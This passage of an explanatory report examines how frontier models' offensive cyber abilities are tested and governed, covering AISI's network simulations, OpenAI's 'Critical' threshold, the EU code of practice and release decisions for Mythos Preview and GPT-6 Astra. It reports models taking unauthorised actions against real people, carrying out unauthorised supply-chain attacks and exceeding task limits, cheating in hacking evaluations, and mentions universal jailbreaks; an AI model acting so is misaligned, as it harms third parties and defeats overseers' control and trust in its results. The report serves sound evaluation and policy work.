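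However, the testers had misconfigured a router, which let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. The models still had no login. AISI calls this a position of "assumed compromise", in a passage that Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. In the next version, AISI plans to test one starting position outside the network and one inside.

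AISI ran all these tests without an internet connection. A test without safeguards can do harm. AISI learned this earlier in 2026, when agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One of the models, Mythos 5, pursued a supply-chain attack, an attack through software that other people use. AISI has since tightened the security of its test environment.

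### What the runs prove about the models

Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence despite the small sample. By the same arithmetic as for the CV tool, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at least 78 per cent of the time under these conditions (0.78<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.05). At the median cost, $10,000 would pay for 59 runs. In Common Criteria terms, the model supplied the expertise and did the work in less than a day.

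The test conditions were easier than those in a well-run company. Nobody was watching the alarms, so the models could probe for 15 hours without being disconnected. The testers had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software updates dated from before September. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, cautioned that the test does not show that a model could evade a capable security team, or that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

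But many real networks are worse protected than the simulated one. Haigh considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks unaided. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh writes that these models' progress changes the risk assessment for every organisation, and advises treating any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

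Because of the setup error, the runs provide little evidence about whether the models could have broken in from outside. The result still matters because attackers often get inside by other means, such as a stolen laptop, and from that point the models worked out their own route to the administrator account in every run.

A failure is much harder to interpret, because the tester may be at fault. AISI describes its results as a minimum and thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve them. In earlier work, AISI showed that raising the limit on computation changes which tasks a model can solve. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures therefore do not show that it is harmless. In tests by the security company Irregular on real software and hardware, the same model solved 17 per cent of the challenges rated Hard (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*), so a customer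 who had seen only the Zero Energy result would have underestimated it.

Testers also have to check successes by reading the logs to see how the model reached its goal. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

Results also become outdated quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported at the time that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. In a later round, Mythos completed the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. By November, other models were solving a hardened network in every completed run, so an April assessment that no model could do this would have held for only about half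 a year.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

Several AI companies define thresholds in advance and link them to safeguards. OpenAI calls its document the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find and develop working attacks of every severity on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems;
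- devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, and expanded the testing of its safeguards. It later released Astra as its first Critical model and gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating. AISI thinks its results support both ratings. Zero Energy mainly provides evidence on the second criterion, because the target was hardened and the models received only a goal. It provides less evidence on the first, which concerns real critical systems. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the Hard challenges but none of the Elite ones.

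The rating changes what a company has to prove. In 2024, AISI published a template for an "inability" argument, which a developer uses to show that a model is safe because it lacks offensive cyber capabilities. OpenAI can no longer use this argument for Astra and has to rely on its safeguards.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to turn a model against networks as lightly watched as Zero Energy, and the safeguards stop 990. The other ten would probably achieve nothing with GPT-5.6 Sol, but nearly all of them would succeed with GPT-6.2 Astra. Safeguards that were adequate for the older model may therefore be far too weak for the newer one, even if they stop the same share of attempts. If someone published a jailbreak that worked half the time, the number of successful attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra would rise to about 500. Such a jailbreak is realistic, because in February 2026 AISI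 presented an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### The decision rule in the EU's code of practice

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not cover a general-purpose model on its own, but separate rules require providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", to assess and mitigate such risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Under its safety and security chapter, the risks to assess and mitigate always include large-scale cyberattacks, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation.

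For each risk, the company sets measurable tiers in advance, based mainly on what a model can do. It also has to justify which results it will accept. Suppose a company places a model in tier 1 if it can take over a weakly defended network unaided, and in tier 2 if it can take over a hardened one. The company will sell a tier 1 model to anyone, provided the safeguards pass a separate test, but will offer a tier 2 model only to vetted security teams. Its new model takes over the weak network and gets two-thirds of the way through the hardened one before the testers' budget runs out.

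Read literally, the result puts the model in tier 1. But the code requires a safety margin to allow for abilities the testers failed to draw out, improvements after the test, and people getting around safeguards. The company should therefore probably treat the model as tier 2, since it might have reached that tier with a larger budget. The code does not specify how wide the margin must be.

Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. The company can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators despite searching early. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty when it decides.

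Under the code, the company may go ahead only if it finds each risk, and all of them together, acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce the risk by adding safeguards, restricting access, or keeping the model off the market, and then assess it again. If the model is already on the market, the company may have to withdraw it. This is stricter than the rule on alternative measures in the draft standard for high-risk systems, because the code treats the lack of a dependable safeguard as a reason not to release the model.

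The rule's weakness is that the company sets the tiers, the acceptance criteria and the margin, and then applies them to its own product. The code does require at least one tier that the model has not reached, so if "Critical" is a company's highest tier for cyberattacks and its model reaches it, the company has to define a higher one. This keeps the scale useful, but the company sets the new limit just after its model has passed the old one.

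None of this is conformity assessment, because no notified body examines the model before release and the company receives no certificate or CE marking. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that signs can use the code to demonstrate that it meets its legal duties, but doing so does not give it a presumption of conformity. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties and must show compliance another way. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including with fines, since August 2026.

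### Claude Mythos Preview, held back in April

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. The company said the model could do hacking and security tasks better than people. It gave access to selected organisations, including AISI, and set up Project Glasswing so that some of the largest technology companies could start fixing the flaws the model found (Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*). The decision implies Anthropic did not trust safeguards alone to keep these capabilities from attackers.

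AISI found Mythos Preview substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. But Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported that AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, called such models "warning shots" but did not yet see a threat to national security. He reasoned that they were exposing more vulnerabilities and "not finding new attacks", as Clarke reports in *Claude Mythos a "warning shot" about AI risks, says top cybersecurity chief*. That assessment was fair in April but no longer fits the Astra models, which devised new techniques to get through Zero Energy.

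Restricted access also left out some defenders. The US National Security Agency had the model, but CISA, which helps protect civilian networks, did not. OpenAI offered government offices its competing GPT-5.4-Cyber, so Anthropic could not control how quickly such tools spread.

Holding a model back mainly gives defenders more time. Haigh cites AISI as reporting that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the leading models by four to six months. Haigh expects some open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Users can run these models without the developer's filters and can train away their refusals. A few months' delay is useful if companies repair their software in that time, but it does little for an organisation that cannot update its old systems.

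### GPT-6 Astra, released with safeguards

OpenAI also found that its model, Astra, was dangerous without safeguards, but released it with safeguards after the extra testing. OpenAI described Astra as more careful than its predecessor and better at staying within the boundaries of a task.

Independent tests, however, found that the model exceeded the limits of its tasks and that there were gaps in monitoring, as Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In simulations, AISI found that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. This problem is separate from jailbreaks, because a filter for malicious requests may not catch an agent that takes unauthorised actions while working for an honest user.

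The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has told developers not to release a system if they cannot adequately control its risks. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the government's accompanying plans contained "no obligation on AI developers" and no new regulatory power (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Under these plans, the developer still decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough to sell it, even if AISI shows that the model can break into a hardened network for $168.
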